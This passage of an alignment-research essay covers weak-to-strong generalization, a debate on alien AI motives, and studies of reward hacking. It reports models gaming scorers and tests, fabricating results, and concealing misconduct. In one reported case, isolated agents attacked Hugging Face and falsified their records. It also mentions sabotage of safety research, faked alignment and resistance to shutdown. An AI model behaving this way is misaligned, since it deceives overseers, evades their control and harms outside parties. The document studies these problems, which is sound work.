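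Training on flawed labels also made the right answer easier to find inside the network. On a group of the language tasks, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity got 72% of answers right before the model was trained on the weak teacher's labels and 78% after. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. The classifiers were themselves trained on correct answers, so this method wouldn't work on tasks where none are available, but the result suggests that the flawed labels had shifted the student's internal activity toward the intended task.

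### Why human text may flatter these results

Burns and colleagues give two reasons to think that the superhuman case will be harder, and both concern pretraining.

The student models had little practice at imitating the small language models that taught them. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so imitating the mistakes of human teachers will be much easier. The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes might then fail to hold, or even reverse.

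The other is that human text contains examples of good performance on the tasks in the experiment. The students had been trained on science questions with correct answers and on discussions of right and wrong, so a weak teacher only had to bring out what they had already learned. Superhuman performance won't appear in the text in the same way, and may be harder to bring out. This is essentially the objection's second premise, and the researchers who stated it were fairly optimistic about their results.

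A small experiment with images tested whether a model can generalize beyond its teacher without having seen the right answers in pretraining. DINO, a vision model that had learned from unlabeled images, was trained on a classification task using labels from AlexNet, a much older and weaker model. DINO did considerably better than AlexNet, so this kind of generalization is possible, at least when the model has learned to represent the things it is classifying.

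### What researchers have found since

To test how much of the effect comes from pretraining, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with hundreds of snapshots of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early snapshots failed to surpass their teachers, but students from later snapshots succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. Success correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its internal activity.

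Their mathematical model explains why the starting point might matter so much. In it, the right concept is a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the student must turn toward it. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, and for difficult concepts the student then learns almost nothing, even from perfect labels. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the right direction for training to turn it further that way.

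Within that region, the pull toward the right direction is at least μr² at a distance r, and the teacher's consistent errors can push the other way with at most φr. The pull is therefore certain to be stronger than the push when r is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the student is guaranteed to get within 0.2 of the right direction, but isn't guaranteed to get closer. Halving the teacher's bias halves that distance. Yao and colleagues can guarantee the effect only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the details, though in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

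This theory supports the optimistic view that pretraining can allow flawed approval to teach the right thing. It also supports the objection, because this works only if the prior already points roughly the right way, and the teacher's consistent mistakes limit the result however good the prior is. On superhuman tasks, the prior may be further off and the mistakes larger. The theory covers a single concept and a very simple network, so we can't use its angles to estimate how far off a language model would be.

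*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. The main limits are the weak teacher and the student's training objective, and too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. This is a difficulty for developers who want to keep training while the reward is still rising.

*Automated Alignment Researchers*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports the largest gain. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. They recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat data. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. The work cost about $18,000.

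There are good reasons not to treat this as a solution. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, and no such server exists for work that nobody can judge. The agents exploited the scoring, too. Anthropic reports that unlimited submissions made this worse, but that limits helped only when they were extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

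The company caught the agents' tricks because people could still examine what the agents had done, which makes the experiment a small example of its own subject.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes asking less of a weak supervisor by having it criticize an answer instead of producing or grading one. A reader who can't prove a theorem may still notice that one line of a proof doesn't follow from the line before. But such criticism can be consistently wrong, and an answer that satisfies every critic may still be incorrect.

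In all these experiments, a weak teacher labels everything, often wrongly. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from easy-to-hard generalization, where the teacher labels the easy examples reliably and the hard ones not at all. Christiano and colleagues imagine training the reporter this second way, which removes the labeling mistakes that reward seeking approval over following intent. But a good score on hard problems wouldn't show that the model had learned intent, because a model that had learned to seek approval would also try to get them right if they were merely difficult. The test has to include problems on which the model's trainers would confidently approve a wrong answer.

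### Whether motives have to be human-like

Both candidates so far are rules a person could follow. Training might instead produce something that fits neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it will, and that the result will be catastrophic.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) sets out their argument before answering it. They argue that current methods give an AI a mix of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behavior in training. In their view, the future that would best satisfy those drives is worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI would take over the world to bring it about because it would be able to.

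Yudkowsky and Soares's favorite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, and gave them drives such as a liking for sex and for energy-rich food. These worked well enough at the time. Then people invented contraception and ice cream, which let them satisfy those drives without having more descendants. On this view, good behavior in training is weak evidence of what a system will do once it has new abilities and options. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers can't avoid this problem by training on the tasks they care about, since those tasks are too long, too difficult or too hard to evaluate.

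Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, and says he speaks only for himself. He finds it plausible but not certain that current methods produce alien motives, partly because of pretraining. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors care about reproductive fitness as such because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn concepts of honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before anyone rewards them. He grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but says that having the concept early makes it more likely that the model's motives will be based on it.

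His main answer is that alien motives needn't be disastrous. If we wanted an AI to remake the world according to its own values, those values would have to be almost exactly right, because an extreme search finds the places where slightly wrong values differ most from ours. But if we aimed for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, its motives would only have to lead it to the right actions in the situations it actually meets.

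Carlsmith compares two tasks for an image classifier. Recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs requires a concept that roughly matches ours, and existing systems do this well even though they make errors no person would make. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a much closer match. He thinks refusing to lie or seize power resembles the first task.

He makes the same point with an invented motive called "schmonesty", which leads to honest behavior throughout training but not in some other cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty could still be honest in every situation that matters. Two honest people may disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we don't usually conclude from this that one of them will cheat us.

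### How far this answer reaches

The comparison with photographs is weakest when the AI is also searching hard for a high score. A search for a faster program will find cheats that the AI doesn't recognize as cheating, whereas ordinary photographs aren't arranged to fool a classifier. Suppose the search produces 10,000 rigged programs, and schmonesty wrongly accepts each with an independent probability of one in 10,000. The chance that it accepts at least one is 63%, and if an accepted one is the fastest program, the AI will choose it. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, in which a system blocked from one route to a goal takes the closest route still open. Carlsmith counts it among the biggest problems for his approach.

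A commenter on the essay doubts that AIs would hold such rules very deeply. People refrain from lying partly because they care about the kind of person they are, but developers mostly train AIs to achieve results. The rule would then be a superficial constraint on a system that works mainly to get around it.

Carlsmith's standard of success also differs from the objection's. He asks whether an AI will avoid catastrophe, and a rigged speedup is not a catastrophe. Even if his argument is entirely right, a model could still do what scores well on every task that nobody can judge.

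More importantly, he sets aside inaccurate training data when he compares instruction-following to recognizing cats. His argument starts from an AI that accurate evaluations show already follows instructions wherever it is safe to test it. The fourth premise is about inaccurate evaluations. If raters reward a convincing but wrong answer, a model that produces another one is generalizing from what was rewarded.

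His partial reply is that people could use other AIs to help them evaluate difficult work. Developers could then keep training on the tasks they care about and check a random sample of the work in depth. The model couldn't tell which jobs they would check, so it wouldn't face an unfamiliar situation when nobody was looking. This works for jobs that someone can judge given enough time and help, but not for the 20-year drug.

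Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make generalization harder to predict. If we knew that a classifier recognized cats exactly as we do, we could be more confident about how it would label a new photograph, and the same goes for honesty. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to refuse power. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, which have fewer chances to do serious damage, will follow instructions about as well as the models of 2025 did and help researchers find a better approach.

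### What would change their minds

Carlsmith thinks that good behavior in unfamiliar situations is evidence about how hard alignment is, and that some pessimists count only the bad cases. If the erratic early behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot was evidence that alignment is hard, the scarcity of similar incidents since should be some evidence that it is easier. He wants researchers to train models in one range of situations, test them in others, and search for cases where the models' motives look strange.

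He would worry more if a model concluded in private reasoning that it wanted a world people would find worthless and should scheme to get it. As of November 2025, he had not seen this. He had seen models deceive people or resist being switched off, but mostly for reasons a person could recognize, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had been taught. He would also worry more if someone gave a theoretical argument that a slight error in an AI's standards of conduct would probably lead to a dangerous grab for power, but the argument would have to explain why models generalize as well as they do.

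According to another passage in the comments, Yudkowsky and Soares were already so pessimistic that early bad behavior didn't change their views much, and good behavior doesn't either. The commenter gives the example of an AI that cares only about reward, which would behave well for as long as its developers could control it. Its good behavior would therefore be no evidence of what it would do afterwards.

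Good behavior in a test is weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy if a reward-seeking AI would be almost as likely to behave well. In a hypothetical case where a trustworthy AI behaves well in 99% of tests and a reward-seeking one in 98%, a good result multiplies the odds of trustworthiness by about 1.01, and seventy independent good results only about double them. Intent and approval are hard to separate for the same reason, but here it is the researchers who can't tell which hypothesis is right. To find out, they need tests in which the two hypotheses predict clearly different behavior.

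One possible test is for non-experts to train a model on tasks they can judge well, then give it tasks on which experts know the non-experts would approve a wrong answer. A model that had learned intent would give the right answer or report that it couldn't find one, while a model that had learned approval would give the answer its raters expected. The test wouldn't reproduce the jump in ability that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and it would be much less useful if the model could detect that an expert was going to read the answer.

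## How frontier models behave on work at and beyond human level

If the objection is right that the prior keeps a model behaving as intended only while it can do the task honestly, the model should cheat more on a harder version of the same task, as long as the shortcuts stay equally easy. Two experiments from May 2026 test this fairly directly, though on tasks that people can do. The evidence on harder work comes mostly from evaluations and incidents in which several factors differed at once.

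### Making the same task harder

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching through logs and speeding up a program. Each task left shortcuts open, such as a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring either. Thaman used fixed rules to judge whether the record of each run contained exploits, then checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and disagreed with three.

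Every job came in a standard version and a hard version, with the same shortcuts in both. The hard version had two to ten times as much data, decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. An honest solution typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. The table shows how often six of the models used an exploit.

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
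| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

All 13 models exploited more on the hard version. The increases for the best-behaved models are too small to be convincing individually, but if each model had been equally likely to exploit more or less, the chance of all 13 exploiting more would have been only about 1 in 8,000.

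The two DeepSeek models share their pretraining, so they started with the same prior. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3 on the standard version and about six times as often on the hard version, where the gap in percentage points was larger. The two models' post-training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. But the prior alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats.

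The hard versions required more honest work, but they also differed in other ways. Thaman added hidden checks, and a model may take a shortcut just because it is running out of time. When Thaman joined the steps of a job into chains, exploits rose sharply in chains of five, the first length at which a model had to meet criteria it couldn't check itself. On a superhuman task, a model may often be unable to tell whether its honest attempt has worked.

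Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty more cleanly in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had five models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, and planted the same two shortcuts in each game, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the rules. They made the games harder in five steps, for instance by adding disks to the tower. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. The samples were small, with ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty.

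Some of these cases may not count as cheating. The instructions didn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity. But three of the models also played series of ten games in which they could remember the earlier games, and once a model had cheated in a series, it almost always cheated again.

### When harder work doesn't mean more cheating

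*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite. Small models that had learned to cheat on a number puzzle cheated less often on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one. The paper suggests that cheating was also harder on the difficult problems. That would fit another result from Roth and colleagues, whose models cheated less when the shortcut was harder to reach.

These findings are compatible if a model's behavior depends on how hard the honest work is compared with the exploit, as we would expect from the earlier calculations about which successes training reinforces.

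A project's size may affect reward hacking separately from its difficulty. In *SpecBench* (2026), the measure of reward hacking never exceeded 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 on projects over 25,000 lines. *SpecBench* attributes this more to the growing number of parts that have to work together than to the difficulty of any one part. A larger project also gives a model more places to cut corners without failing a test.

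More capable models hacked less in *SpecBench*, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating on programming problems fell as Anthropic's reasoning models improved. But *EvilGenie* can't rule out that the better models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly and never on the others. If an early version can't solve 40 tasks out of 100 and a later one can't solve 10, cheating falls from 20% to 5%. The model's conduct on tasks beyond its ability hasn't changed, so a benchmark made up only of such tasks would show 50% both times. In Thaman's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on standard tasks and a few on hard ones, which fits this pattern.

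*EvilGenie* also found far more cheating on ambiguous problems, although it included only nine. Superhuman tasks may often be similarly ambiguous, because nobody has yet had to decide exactly what counts as doing them properly.

### Whether these models resemble people under pressure

Models often explain their exploits in ways that sound human. In one of Thaman's runs, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model and report how well it worked, but it made up plausible results and submitted an empty file in place of the model. It wrote in its reasoning that it should prioritize a valid submission given the time constraints, an excuse an overworked analyst might also use. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of the runs with exploits included an explicit rationale of some kind.

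Roth and colleagues told their models either simply to win, that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that they would be replaced if they failed. Cheating rates differed little between these prompts, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the stronger threats. We might expect threats to increase cheating if the models were imitating people under pressure. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating in every model but didn't eliminate it.

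The difficulty of the work affected these models more than the stakes did. That looks more like a habit of taking whichever route seems most likely to succeed than like a character cheating out of fear. Reward could teach such a habit, though many people have it too. The models may also have treated the threats as part of a test.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how the researchers treated cheating:

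| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. When METR excluded the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so Sol must have cheated in every run of those tasks.

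METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined models from several companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating. According to METR's June progress report (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

These results suggest that cheating becomes a serious problem on long tasks, but they don't show that difficulty is the cause. A job that takes a person several days is also harder to check than a ten-minute one, and its environment has more faults to exploit. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

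In some runs, Sol gained access to hidden tests or to code that described the expected answer, much as a dishonest student might look for a copy of the exam. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. This only partly resembles a person asking a friend to cover for them, because people have no copies of themselves to ask.

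### Tasks that nobody could do

An impossible task is the extreme case of the objection, because honest work never succeeds at it. It is a useful case because, unlike with a superhuman task, people know what a model should do, which is to report that the task can't be done.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages and began organizing ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that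 hosts AI models and data.

The investigators had another AI label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade them, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60 agents, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

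The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, so the actual scoring gave them no reason to attack anyone. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they got their answers. They went to great trouble to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so their behavior depended on how they expected to be graded. This resembles the approval hypothesis, under which a model works out what its judges will accept.

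Some of the reasoning is recognizably human. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a compromised system. A few considered alerting people, but none did.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could only benefit other agents, and the investigators saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. A model trained only to maximize the score on its own task would have little reason to do this. The behavior could come from human text, since people make such sacrifices for a group, or from training, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

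Reward seems to better explain how the agents tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those studied showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. But they showed little interest in disguising the reasoning in which they planned this, whereas a person hiding their actions would be unlikely to leave a written record of the plan. METR suggests that the agents may have learned to disregard their reasoning text because OpenAI tries not to train on it, but isn't sure of this.

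The investigation has several limitations. OpenAI chose the period it covered, supplied the records and could remove confidential information, though METR judged that the removals didn't affect its main conclusions. The investigators spent only six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model also made up about 5% of the agents involved, and nearly all the others were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

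The records also came from agents that had joined in the messages or showed signs of taking part in the attack, so we can't infer from them how many of the other agents with impossible tasks gave up honestly.

### What rewarding an exploit teaches

The investigators didn't examine how the agents' training had produced this behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) suggests one way it could happen. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose checks could be fooled, and the models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

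Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time.

The researchers then put the model in unrelated situations. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The combined misconduct score rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. In the five runs where the model cheated, the score was between 0.25 and 0.36.

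MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting. This also worked for Jose and Stastny. Their model still cheated, but its misconduct score was about the same as that of models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated the Anthropic study, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

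The persona selection model would predict the main result. The prior evidently still affects a model when honest success is impossible, through the association between cheating and bad character. That association didn't prevent the cheating, and it made the consequences worse because the model learned more from the reward than how to pass a test.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then defended this view even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more favorably. But when it later learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A model's stated opinion of cheating can therefore poorly predict what it will learn from being rewarded for cheating.

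The documents worked better when they introduced a new association. In a separate test, the researchers linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the model expressed those views after it learned to cheat. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal to write training text about AIs that do superhuman work honestly, because human text contains few associations with such work that the new text would have to override. But the experiments used only one model.

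### Hard work done as intended

In Thaman's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used a detected exploit in less than 2% of the hard versions of the tasks, although they had the same shortcuts available as the other models. This shows that a model can keep to its intended behavior when the work gets harder. However, these tasks were far from superhuman, and all of them had honest solutions.

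Models also did honest work when the shortcuts were closed. Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so most of the cheating had apparently been unnecessary. But on a task where honest work almost never succeeds, a stricter check would mostly replace cheating with failure.

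The most impressive honest results, such as GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, show that a model can go beyond existing human results without cheating. But the proof checker would have rejected almost any trick, so we can't tell from these results whether the model would have worked honestly under a weaker check.

A low rate of detected cheating is also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Sol already showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether a better-behaved model had learned honesty or concealment.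 OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.
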